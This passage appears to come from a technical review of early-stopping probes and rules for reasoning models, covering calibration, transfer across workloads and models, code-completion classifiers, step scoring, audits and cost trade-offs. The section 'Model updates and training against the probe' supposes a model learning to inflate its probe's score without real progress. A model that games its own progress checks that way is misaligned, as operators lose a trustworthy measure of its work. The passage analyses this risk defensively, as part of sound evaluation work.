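| Test set | Full reasoning | Correctness probe: accuracy, saving | Consistency probe: accuracy, saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.1%, 6% | 88.2%, 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 65.8%, 18% | 43.1%, 45% |
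| GPQA | 58.0% | 52.6%, 21% | 44.7%, 55% |
| HumanEval | 94.9% | 71.8%, 7% | 70.7%, 26% |

The correctness probe is more accurate in every row, but it also stops much later. On HumanEval, the consistency probe saved nearly four times as many tokens and lost one more point of accuracy, which most operators would call the better result. On AIME it lost 31 points, but any probe that cut 45% of those traces might have done the same. Only a comparison at equal savings could show which probe is better.

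In the rerun, the two probes removed nearly the same share of the reasoning in only one comparison, on HumanEval with the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model. Both removed about 4%, and accuracy was 27.6% with the correctness probe and 9.6% with the consistency probe. The correctness probe did better, but both accuracies were too low for either probe to be usable. s1K contains no code, and even for Qwen3-8B, HumanEval accuracy fell by 23 points with the correctness probe, which removed only 7% of the reasoning.

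Wu and colleagues appropriately compared accuracy over a range of token counts, so the evidence leans towards the consistency label. But this evidence comes from one model and three benchmarks, and the Ministral results are a reason to check the finding before relying on it.

### Recalibration

Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark, with a 5% limit on lost-correct risk, and tested them on another. The risk exceeded this limit in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. After recalibration on the new benchmark, it was under the limit in all 44.

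These rules use forced answers rather than hidden states, so the result applies to probes only by analogy. Probes could well transfer less well, because a direction in the hidden states may combine information about the answer with information about the subject matter, whereas a forced answer that has repeated five times is the same kind of evidence on any dataset.

Transfer from short traces to long ones should be the riskiest, because the learned rule takes trace length into account. On GSM8K, an answer that still stands after 1,000 tokens is nearly always final, but on GPQA-Diamond the model may still be thousands of tokens away from settling on an answer. Calibrating the rule on questions like those in GSM8K gives it no examples of answers that settle this late.

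Recalibrating a probe means keeping its weights and choosing a new threshold on labelled questions from the new workload. A 5% risk limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 such questions. Recalibration restores control of the risk but does not guarantee the same savings. If the probe still ranks the new cases well, the new threshold may save about as much reasoning as before. If its ranking has collapsed, the only thresholds that meet the limit will be so strict that the model almost always reasons to the end, and the probe needs retraining.

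If only the share of right answers has changed, the operator can correct the odds calculation by updating that share. Fifty labelled answers to different questions from the new workload would estimate it to within about 14 percentage points. This correction gives no guarantee and fails if the scores have changed in other ways, but it could prevent the worst errors while the operator collects a proper calibration set.

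The operator also has to notice when the workload has changed. Dong and colleagues recommend periodically running both the stopping rule and full reasoning on a labelled sample of the service's traffic, and recalibrating if the share of lost questions exceeds the limit. Without labels, the service could still measure the share of questions on which stopping changes the answer. That share is an upper bound on the lost-correct risk, though it may be a loose one on hard questions, where many changes replace one wrong answer with another.

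### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's raw scores for the vocabulary by the temperature, *T*, before turning them into probabilities. A small *T* favours the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

Temperature affects hidden states only through the text the model writes, for example by changing how often it goes off topic or repeats itself. The same text gives the same hidden states at any temperature, so the probe gives it the same score. A new temperature is therefore a milder change than a new subject.

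Akgül and colleagues trained their probes on traces generated at temperature 0.6 and used them at temperatures 0.6 and 0. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at the 90% setting, the probe saved 42.9% of tokens at temperature 0.6, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.9%. At temperature 0, it saved 54.8%, and accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. The probe did better at the temperature it was not trained on, probably because small models fall into loops more easily when they always take the most likely token, and stopping a loop saves many tokens.

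They argue that rules based on the model's confidence are more sensitive to temperature, because DEER lost 9.0% of its baseline accuracy at a temperature of 0 and 13.8% at 0.6. But the probe's result worsened by a similar amount, from a gain of 3.6% to a loss of 0.7%. The probe was more accurate than DEER at both temperatures, but these figures are little evidence that it was more stable.

It is also unclear whether the threshold carried over. The paper describes a single calibration at 0.6 in one place and separate thresholds for each model and temperature in another. If the thresholds were separate, the experiment shows only that the probe's ranking holds when the temperature changes. Recording new traces at the new setting and recalibrating takes much less work than retraining, so an operator has little reason to risk reusing the old threshold.

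### Training on several domains

An operator who expects mixed traffic can train a probe on mixed data. Nagle and colleagues trained one probe on a mixture of MATH, older AIME problems, Python exercises and multiple-choice science questions, and compared it with four specialist probes, each tested on its own domain. The mixed probe averaged 78% accuracy and removed 32% of the reasoning, while the specialists averaged 77% and removed 33.5%. The difference is small, so the single probe is more practical, because a service with four specialists must first identify the type of each question.

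Setting a separate threshold for each domain also added little. Nagle and colleagues tried all 625 ways of assigning one of five thresholds to each of four benchmarks. Even the best combinations, chosen using the test results, were only slightly better than a single threshold for all four.

Mixed training may work partly because it lets the probe learn a different baseline score for each subject. Zhang and colleagues plotted hidden states from their four datasets, and the logic puzzles formed a group clearly separate from the mathematics. A probe trained on both can use that difference to lower its scores on subjects where correct answers are rarer. This would correct the kind of calibration error that a probe trained on MATH has on AIME.

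However, it would do so only for subjects in the mixture. Every benchmark in this comparison had a counterpart in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on law or medicine. Training on three of the domains and testing on the fourth would be more informative. The single-domain versions suggest that the outcome would depend on the training and test domains, since the probe trained on mathematics transferred well to code, but the one trained on code did not transfer well to science.

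### A new probe for each model

A trained probe is specific to the model it was trained on. Its weights do not fit a model whose hidden states have a different length. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the weights to work, because models trained separately can store the same information along different directions. Nagle and colleagues do not expect their probe to transfer between model families without fine-tuning, and they train a new one for every model, including two sizes of the same family.

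Akgül and colleagues describe their method as generalizing across architectures. This applies to the training procedure, which they repeated for each of three models. An operator can therefore expect the procedure to work on another open-weight model that writes similar traces, but still has to generate new traces, label them and train again.

The amount of data used to build a probe for a new model varies widely. Akgül and colleagues used 1,400 training problems and 700 calibration problems for each of their two larger models, with one trace per problem. Nagle and colleagues used about 110,000 traces per model. A service that changes its model every few months may be better off with a small probe, even if it is slightly less accurate.

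Thresholds may not carry over either, even when the procedure is the same. When Nagle and colleagues retrained the correctness probe from thought calibration, the threshold was 0.65 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. They attribute the difference to lower scores on the Qwen3 models. But they also allowed a risk of 25% for Qwen3 and 10% for Ministral, and a higher risk limit lowers the threshold by itself, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

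Rules that use forced answers transfer more easily, because every model produces answers and token probabilities, so these rules need no retraining. Their thresholds can still be wrong for a new model. Akgül and colleagues note that Nemotron-8B assigns lower confidence to its intermediate answers than Qwen-based models do, so DEER stops it much less often. A probe trained on Nemotron's own hidden states can adapt to this lower confidence, but it requires a new training run.

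## Probes that stop for reasons other than a finished answer

The stopping loop works with any label researchers can attach to a decision point. They can train a probe to detect that a question is too hard for the model, that the requested code is complete, or that a reasoning step is wrong. The consequences of a mistaken stop differ greatly between these uses.

### Giving up on a question

The rising lower threshold that Wang and colleagues use makes the software abandon questions on which the score doesn't improve fast enough.

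The score estimates whether the *current* answer is right, so it can be low early in a trace that will succeed. A more direct label for hopelessness would be whether the full trace ends in a wrong answer. *Internal Value Functions* uses hidden states to predict nearly this, the likelihood that a partial trace will reach the right answer.

When a probe is used to decide whether a model should give up, it matters much less if the probe detects only the question's difficulty, because the decision depends mostly on difficulty. The probes that David and Afzal et al. used to predict success at or near the start of reasoning may therefore be better suited to this use, though they would still make many mistakes on their own.

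To measure the benefit of the lower threshold, Wang and colleagues pooled AIME and GPQA questions and marked each as solvable if Qwen3-8B got it right with the full token budget. They built test sets with solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. The score was the model's confidence in its forced answer, and they counted abandoned questions as wrong.

When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings and the lower one added little. In the other two sets, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the token limit, so adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy. In a representative setting, traces for most solvable questions stopped at the upper threshold, and those for most unsolvable ones stopped at the lower. Wang and colleagues plot these results but do not give percentages for the savings or for the solvable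 questions abandoned.

The mix of questions also determines how many right answers a rule loses for each hopeless attempt it cuts short. Suppose a rule abandons 80% of unsolvable questions and 5% of solvable ones. If 600 of 800 questions are solvable, it cuts short 160 hopeless attempts and loses 30 right answers, a ratio of about five to one. If only 200 are solvable, it cuts short 480 and loses 10, or 48 to one. A rule that is wasteful in a service with easy questions can therefore be very useful in one with hard questions.

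The "unsolvable" label is uncertain because it probably comes from a single trace per question. If so, the model would get some of these questions right on another attempt, and for those, starting again might be better than giving up.

Wang and colleagues also tested a hidden-state probe, a two-layer correctness classifier for Qwen3-8B. They compared it with the model's confidence, the entropy of its next-token prediction and a token count. Their procedure consistently selected the probe as the most efficient signal. But they trained the probe on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and evaluated it on problems from 1983 to 2025, so its training data probably included most of the test problems. The comparison also used only the upper threshold, so it doesn't show whether a probe is a better signal for giving up.

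The lower threshold is more fragile than the upper one because its shape depends on the number of tokens. A rule that requires progress by 4,000 tokens will abandon questions that take longer. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the lower threshold on short traces and tested it on long ones, it did not reliably keep the risk within the limit, while the upper threshold was affected much less.

A consistency probe can cut hopeless attempts short without a separate label for them. The one Wu and colleagues trained did this on GPQA-Diamond. Traces on unsolved questions were longer, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because they grouped traces by length as well as by outcome. They suggest that the model may have been stuck in a cycle.

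Wang and colleagues point out that stopping rules based on stability can't distinguish a solved question from one the model can't solve. In the second case, the software returns a wrong answer as if the model had finished. A service that detects these cases can tell the user that the model gave up, or pass the question to a stronger model.

### Ending code when the function is complete

An earlier classifier, from *When to Stop?* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), dealt with a simpler kind of waste, in which code models finish the requested function and then keep writing more functions, tests or repeated comments. The researchers checked 2,000 outputs from five models by hand and found excess text in 59–100% of them, depending on the model and programming language. On Python problems, every output of CodeLlama-7B ran to the 300-token limit, although the useful part averaged 51 tokens.

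Their system, CodeFast, labels its training data automatically:

1. A parser finds the requested function and any other functions it calls.
2. Every token up to the last line of these functions gets the label "continue".
3. The tokens of the next line get the label "stop", and the software discards the rest.
4. If the parser can't find the boundary, for example because the model wrote only comments, ChatGPT marks it. Human annotators judged 95.7% of its cuts to be correct.

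A linear classifier reads the final-layer hidden state at every token. The software collects its predictions over a whole line of code and stops generation only if most of them are "stop".

Across five models and four programming languages, generation was 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast. The share of problems solved on the first attempt changed for only one of the 20 model-language pairs, from 41.2% to 41.0%, or one problem in 500. Without the vote, StarCoder's speedup on Python rose from 2.59 to 6.21 times, but the share of problems solved fell from 42.6% to 39.2%, because a single false alarm could cut off a function mid-line.

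Guo and colleagues found that the classifier scored excess code between 0.9 and 1 and needed code between 0 and 0.1, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. Few probes on reasoning traces separate their two classes so clearly. Detecting excess code is easier because the end of a function is visible in the text and a parser can usually find it. In Python, even a rule that stops at a new line starting with "def" removes some of the excess. The classifier's main advantage over such rules is that it works in several languages without hand-written patterns.

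The speedups depend on the token limit, as they do for reasoning models that fail to stop. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-6.7B wrote an average of 300 tokens with a limit of 300 and 1,989 with a limit of 2,000.

Later work replaces the classifier with tests. *Babbling Suppression* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) presents a method that looks for a complete function while the model writes, checks its syntax and runs it against tests that the developer supplies. If all the tests pass, generation stops. The method needs no training and no access to hidden states, whereas a classifier like CodeFast's needs retraining for each model.

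Energy use fell by up to 65% for Python and 62% for Java. Of 40 pairings of model and benchmark, 35 used fewer tokens but only 29 used less energy on average, so in at least six pairings the checks used at least as much energy as the shorter output saved. Accuracy can't fall if the same tests determine both when to stop and whether the program is correct. In ordinary use, a developer's tests may miss a mistake, although the model might not have corrected it if it had continued.

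The two methods also differ when the model writes a wrong function. Code that fails its tests never triggers the test-based rule, so the model may keep writing until it reaches the limit. CodeFast's classifier detects only whether the function is complete, so it can stop generation whether or not the function is correct. For a model that solves fewer than half of its problems, stopping after wrong functions could account for a large part of the savings.

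In reasoning models, most of the wasted tokens now come before the code. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) tested three models that used 13,000 to 18,000 tokens per code-generation problem. Its stopping rule checks the reasoning trace for text patterns classed as negative and doesn't use a hidden-state probe. The rule cut token use by 30–69% across models and coding tasks, but the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell by 1.21 to 7.42 percentage points. With GLM-5.1, for example, it saved 52.5% of tokens on code generation, and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.1%. It is harder to tell when a model has reasoned enough about a program than to recognize the end of a function.

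### Stopping at a faulty step

A probe can also score the individual steps of a solution. This is usually done by a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge reasoning steps. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) built ReProbe, a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters. Its training labels come from a language model or from self-supervision. ReProbe is 150 to 810 times smaller than the reward models they compared it with, and they report no loss in the quality of its judgements.

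Such scores can guide beam search, in which the model writes several continuations, the software stops the lowest-scoring ones and the model extends the rest. A system that generates a single trace could instead delete a low-scoring step and let the model try again.

For Qwen3-8B, ReProbe's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.604 when it combined the token states within each step. A version that worked token by token reached 0.580, and a linear probe reached 0.509. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, so on average about 60% of the steps that ReProbe picks out are the right ones. Random guessing would score the share of positive examples, rather than 0.5 as with AUROC, so 0.509 can be much better than chance if positives are rare.

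If a probe often raises false alarms, it matters how much text each restart deletes. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, independently of each other. In an error-free solution of 20 steps, it would raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, so a system that restarted the whole trace at each alarm would rarely finish an attempt. Rewriting only the flagged step would add about 2.2 steps on average, or 11%. But this works only if the probe flags the right step, and Subhnil and Belkhiter found that no single probe located the first error better than a rule based on length.

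### Dropping one attempt among many

Judging a whole attempt is easier than finding the faulty step in it. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, applied this to majority voting, in which a model writes many traces for the same question and the most common answer wins. Their system, STEP, labels every step in a trace 1 if the trace ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. These labels are crude because a failed trace can contain many correct steps, but they avoid the need to judge each step separately.

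A two-layer probe reads the final-layer state at the end of each paragraph, and the software averages the probe's scores over the trace. The software uses no stopping threshold and drops the trace with the lowest average when the server's memory is full. At the end, it chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining traces, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, with 64 traces per question, the results were:

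| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all traces | 86.7% | 1,454,000 | 1,430 s |
| DeepConf, drops traces with low model confidence | 90.0% | 842,000 | 933 s |
| STEP | 88.3% | 1,132,000 | 675 s |

STEP used more tokens than DeepConf but took less time. When memory runs out, a server normally pauses some traces and later rebuilds their stored computations. In one test, waiting took up about 40% of the total time. STEP avoids this waiting by dropping a trace as soon as memory is full.

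Liang and colleagues report an average time saving of 45–70%, but most of that saving comes from long competition problems. For the same model, the saving was only 8–12% on GPQA-Diamond and two sets of code and logic questions, where memory was probably full less often.

STEP's results also suggest that hidden states contain information that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. All 64 traces answer the same question, so a probe that detected only difficulty would give them similar scores and could not improve the vote. STEP was more accurate than the plain majority vote in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark in the main results, by a median of 1.5 points. Length may explain part of this, since wrong traces tend to be longer. On one AIME problem, wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300. Comparing STEP with a method that drops the longest traces would help show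 how much length matters.

### The price of a wrong stop

A simple calculation shows how strict each kind of stop should be. Let *V* be the value of a right answer, measured in tokens, *S* the number of tokens saved by stopping, and *p* the probability that stopping is harmless. Stopping is worthwhile if

*S* > (1 − *p*)*V*, or *p* > 1 − *S*/*V*.

Suppose a right answer is worth 20,000 tokens. Giving up after 4,000 tokens of a 10,000-token budget saves 6,000, so *p* has to be above 0.70. Stopping a code model 200 tokens before its limit saves so little that *p* has to be above 0.99. CodeFast could meet this requirement more easily than most probes because its scores separate the two classes clearly.

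Dropping one trace out of 64 is much less risky. If losing a correct trace changes the result of the vote one time in 100, the expected loss is 200 tokens, so dropping even a trace that is certain to be correct is worthwhile if it saves more than that. The risk grows as fewer traces remain.

When a probe triggers restarts, missing a faulty step is a worse mistake than rewriting a sound one. If rewriting a faulty step rescues the answer a quarter of the time, and a rescued answer is worth 20,000 tokens, then rewriting that step is worth 5,000 tokens on average. If a rewrite takes 100 tokens, it is worthwhile for any step with more than a 2% chance of being faulty, provided the probe's score is calibrated well enough to identify such steps.

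## Risks of trusting the probe

### Errors the model has settled on

A consistency probe also stops generation when the model has settled on a wrong answer. Liu and Wang acknowledge that convergence does not guarantee correctness, especially on hard benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME. The usual reply is that full reasoning would have ended in the same wrong answer.

Studies of what models write after their first answer mostly support this reply. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared successive answers in the traces of eight models and found that most later attempts reaffirm the existing answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them, and all five were formatting corrections. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Together, the two models left at least 62 wrong answers uncorrected.

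Corrections are more common in *REIN* (2026), where a model drafts an answer and reflects on it before giving a final one. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). A rule that always stopped at the draft would have lost correct answers on 2.6% of all questions and gained them on 0.7%. The 2.6% loss is within a 5% limit on lost-correct risk, but the rule would have prevented the correction of about one wrong draft in nine.

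A stopping rule can also end generation before the model has worked out any answer, which adds to the losses. The table shows this for the learned rule on forced answers, which Dong and colleagues tested at a 5% limit. The gains are calculated from their risk and accuracy figures. The last column counts traces that had the right answer at some check but ended on a wrong one.

| Benchmark and model | Lost by stopping | Gained by stopping | Right at some check, wrong at the end |
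|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 1.8% | 1.1% | 14.1% |

In all four rows, the reasoning that the rule cut off would have corrected more answers than it ruined. The last column may overstate how many right answers are lost on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among a few options will sometimes pick the right one by chance. The rule recovered only a small share of these lost answers.

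Liu and Wang give two examples of ruined answers from NaturalQuestions that are also less clear than they look. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model mentioned the right name, Moira Kelly, but only as one guess among several, and dismissed it in the next sentence. A probe would have been unlikely to stop there. Asked for the king of Kalinga in the Mauryan period, the model first mentioned Ashoka, the benchmark's answer. It then sensibly read the ambiguous question as asking for a local ruler, since Ashoka was the emperor who conquered Kalinga.

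*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) describes GPQA-Diamond questions on which the model's chance of a right answer starts fairly high and falls as it keeps reasoning. The paper's stopping rule waits until the model's uncertainty about its next token is steady, but on these questions the uncertainty either never became steady or did so after the best stopping point. A consistency probe would probably have the same problem, because it also waits for the model to settle.

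A single high score doesn't always mean that the model has settled on an answer. On a mix of hard mathematics benchmarks, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping based on the model's confidence at one step gave 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full reasoning. In the 48-step trace from Wu and colleagues described earlier, the consistency score was 0.72 when the answer first appeared at step 38, fell to 0.48 as the model checked its work, and rose to 0.99 at step 41. With a threshold of 0.7 and no smoothing, the rule would have stopped the model before the check. This would have done no harm because the answer was right, but a wrong answer could have produced the same score.

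Stopping a trace early can make a wrong answer harder to detect, even if the model would have given the same answer without the stop. Traces that reach the token limit usually fail, so an operator can use length to spot unsolved questions. The consistency probe from Wu and colleagues tends to cut these traces short, which removes that signal. A second probe, trained on correctness labels, could flag doubtful answers when generation stops. It would add almost no computation but would need calibration on similar questions.

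### Losses concentrated on hard questions

A stopping rule can meet a limit on average loss and still do badly on hard questions. Suppose a service receives 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and stopping early turns a right answer into a wrong one on 1% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones. That is 9 + 21 = 30 questions, or 3% of the total, which is within a 5% limit. But if full reasoning gets half of the hard questions right, the rule has lost 21 of those 50 right answers.

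The average loss also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If *s* is the share of hard questions, the overall loss is 1% + 20% × *s*, so it exceeds 5% once more than a fifth of the questions are hard. A popular new feature or the start of exam season could raise the share that much, even if users ask no new types of question.

Results from Akgül and colleagues show a similar pattern across benchmarks. With QwQ-32B at the 80% confidence setting, the same probe gave these results:

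| Test set | Accuracy, full → early | Net loss as a share of right answers | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% → 90.4% | 5% | 45.2% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% → 87.0% | 4% | 36.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% → 77.5% | 14% | 41.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 50.0% | 29% | 33.3% |

The AIME result is a net loss of six correct answers on 30 questions, so the exact loss rate is uncertain. Part of the difference may also come from using a probe trained on MATH problems. Comparing losses on easier and harder questions within one workload would give more direct evidence about difficulty. Still, stopping early lost the most correct answers and saved the fewest tokens on the hardest test.

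David's probe for predicting success was less accurate on hard questions, and waiting for more of the trace did little to change this. *First Try Matters* found that models reconsider their answers less often on difficult problems than on easy ones, so traces on difficult problems, where a mistake is most likely, contain less repetition to cut.

Stopping too early probably does the most harm on questions that the model can solve only after long reasoning. It matters less on the very hardest questions, which the model gets wrong anyway.

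One remedy is to set a separate limit for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on the related problem of whether a model should answer a question or abstain. When the share of hard questions rose, a single overall limit failed in 31–39% of trials, while separate limits held or nearly held. The same was true when another model's scores determined which questions were hard, so the result doesn't depend on using the same score for the threshold and the groups.

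The protection reduced how many questions the system answered. In the paper's comparison of groupings, a system with one overall limit answered 85% of questions and broke its limit in 11% of trials. Grouping by subject halved the violations, and the system still answered 83%. Grouping by both subject and difficulty ended the violations, but the system then answered only 48%.

For a stopping rule, the equivalent drawback is fewer early stops. In the invented example, letting the model finish on every hard question would reduce the losses from 30 to 9. If the rule saved 25% of tokens on both groups and hard traces were three times as long as easy ones, the overall saving would fall only to about 19%. The operator would have to recognize hard questions in advance, but a probe on the prompt could help, since such probes detect difficulty fairly well.

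Separate limits also need more calibration data. Two groups with a joint confidence of 95% need at least 72 questions each. Getting 72 questions from the hardest tenth would mean randomly sampling about 720 questions.

### Losses that live traffic cannot reveal

If the probe stops the model too early, the model never writes the later answer that would show the stop was premature. Dong and colleagues point out that the answers served to users therefore cannot be used to monitor this risk, and that an answer cut off too early looks like any other. User complaints can show that accuracy has fallen, but not whether the cause was early stopping or harder questions.

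The recommended regular audit compares early stopping with full reasoning on labelled questions, and it needs only one trace per question. The software records where the probe would have stopped, forces an answer from a copy of the trace at that point, and lets the original continue. The audit uses only a few more tokens than full reasoning, and the user can receive the full-reasoning answer.

The number of questions an audit needs depends on how small a problem the operator wants to detect. With a limit of 5%, an audit of 200 questions should raise an alarm at 16 or more losses, because a rule with a true risk of exactly 5% would produce that many only 4% of the time. If the true risk had risen to 10%, the audit would detect it 86% of the time, but it would detect a rise to 7% only about a third of the time. Detecting that smaller rise 80% of the time would take roughly 800 questions.

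In a sample of 800 answers, only those that stopping changes need to be labelled by hand. If stopping changes 8% of them, someone has to check only 64.

A random audit gives only a rough estimate of the loss rate in small groups. In the example above, 200 random questions would include about 20 hard ones, and the rule would lose about four of these. Four losses in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 44%. An operator who suspects uneven losses should sample more of the hard questions and weight the results to match the traffic.

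### Shorter explanations

Early stopping also shortens the reasoning that a user or reviewer might read. Liu and Wang checked by hand whether the shortened reasoning still supported the answer, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA. They looked only at questions that the model got right with full reasoning:

- In 63.6% of cases, the probe stopped late, after the model had already reached the right answer and gone on reasoning.
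- In 18.2%, it stopped as soon as the right answer appeared, with reasoning that supported it.
- In 3%, the answer was right but the shortened reasoning did not support it.
- The remaining 15% or so were stops that led to a wrong answer.

They conclude that unsupported answers are relatively rare. The percentages fit a sample of 33 traces, so the 3% would be a single trace among the 28 with right answers, and the true share could be as high as 18%. Most of the traces also contained a full derivation because the probe stopped late. A threshold that stopped generation earlier would save more tokens but probably leave more answers without support.

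A match between the answer and the last line of the reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning supports the answer. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Most of these were ordinary chat models reading prepared reasoning, so the rates may differ for a reasoning model that is cut off partway through its own reasoning. But when a small model is forced to answer, it may just repeat a number the text has just stated.

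A good probe mostly removes checking. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, these checks largely repeat the earlier reasoning and add little diagnostic information, so a reader usually loses little. Removing a check matters more when it uses a different method or expresses a real doubt. A reviewer who sees that the model solved a problem in two ways has better grounds for trusting it, but a rule that stops at the word "wait" tends to cut the trace just before the second attempt.

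Many stopping rules force a short answer, so the user loses the explanation that the model normally writes after its reasoning. Forcing a short answer can also make it wrong. When Dong and colleagues tested two tasks with longer answers, sorting words and completing bracket sequences, about a quarter of the forced answers hit the 48-token cap. Even after full reasoning, forced answers were right 66.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the model's normal responses. A service that needs explanations can close the reasoning early and let the model write its usual response, but this saves fewer tokens.

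### Model updates and training against the probe

The probe experiments described so far kept the model's weights fixed, so they do not directly measure how well a probe works after its model is updated, but there is reason to expect problems. If fine-tuning changes a hidden state from *h* to *h* + *d*, the weighted sum in a linear probe changes by *w*·*d*, where *w* is the probe's weight vector. If this change is the same for every state, a new threshold corrects it because the ranking is preserved, but if it differs between finished and unfinished reasoning, the probe needs retraining.

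An operator can test whether a model update has changed the probe's scores by running stored traces through the updated model and comparing the old and new scores. The text is the same, so any difference comes from the hidden states. This is much faster than generating new traces, because the model only has to process existing text. The operator still has to recalibrate on new traces, because the updated model may also reason differently.

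Training the model to satisfy its own probe is a more serious threat. Suppose the training rewards high probe scores, and the model learns to add a multiple *c* of the probe's weights to every hidden state. The sum becomes

*w*·(*h* + *c**w*) + *b* = *w*·*h* + *b* + *c*‖*w*‖².

A model could learn to raise the probe's score without getting closer to an answer. If it adds *c**w* to its hidden state, where *w* is the probe's weight vector, the probe's weighted sum rises by *c*‖*w*‖². When that increase is 3, a state with a sum of −2 goes from a score of 0.12 to 0.73. The model could also learn to write confident phrases that raise the score. Either way, the probe would lose its value as a measure of progress.

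This pressure could arise without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues suggest using their probes to pick out examples of efficient reasoning for training other models. If the probe sometimes stops too early, a model trained on those examples would learn to do the same. Keeping only examples with verified correct answers would remove the obvious mistakes but keep some lucky guesses.

Akgül and colleagues propose, as future work, training the model and probe together so that a linear probe can read the model's state more easily. This could strengthen the signal if the labels still come from real forced answers, because training would then reward a clear difference between right and wrong answers instead of a high score for both.

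Recalibrating after a training update gives some protection in every case, because a probe that the update made unreliable would usually fail Learn-then-Test at any useful threshold. Keeping a threshold from before the update is dangerous because it skips this check.

### When to let the model finish

An operator can calculate how many tokens a stopping rule saves for each right answer it loses. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the learned rule that Dong and colleagues tested saved about 1,090 tokens per question and lost the right answer on 2.9% of them, or about 37,500 tokens saved per lost answer. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, it saved a larger percentage of tokens, but the traces were much shorter, so it saved only about 14,000 tokens per lost answer.

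Even at $10 per million tokens, 37,500 tokens cost less than 40 cents. Apart from the value of a faster reply, stopping early at that price makes sense only if a lost answer does less than 40 cents of harm. That may be true of practice exercises or drafts that someone will check anyway, but it is unlikely for a medical dose or a change to production code. Dong and colleagues advise keeping full reasoning available where errors could have serious consequences.

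Full reasoning is also the right default when there are too few labelled questions to calibrate a threshold, after a model update or a known change in traffic, and whenever an audit finds too many losses. If a single answer is doubtful and the service has kept the trace, it can remove the forced answer and let the model continue from where the probe stopped it.
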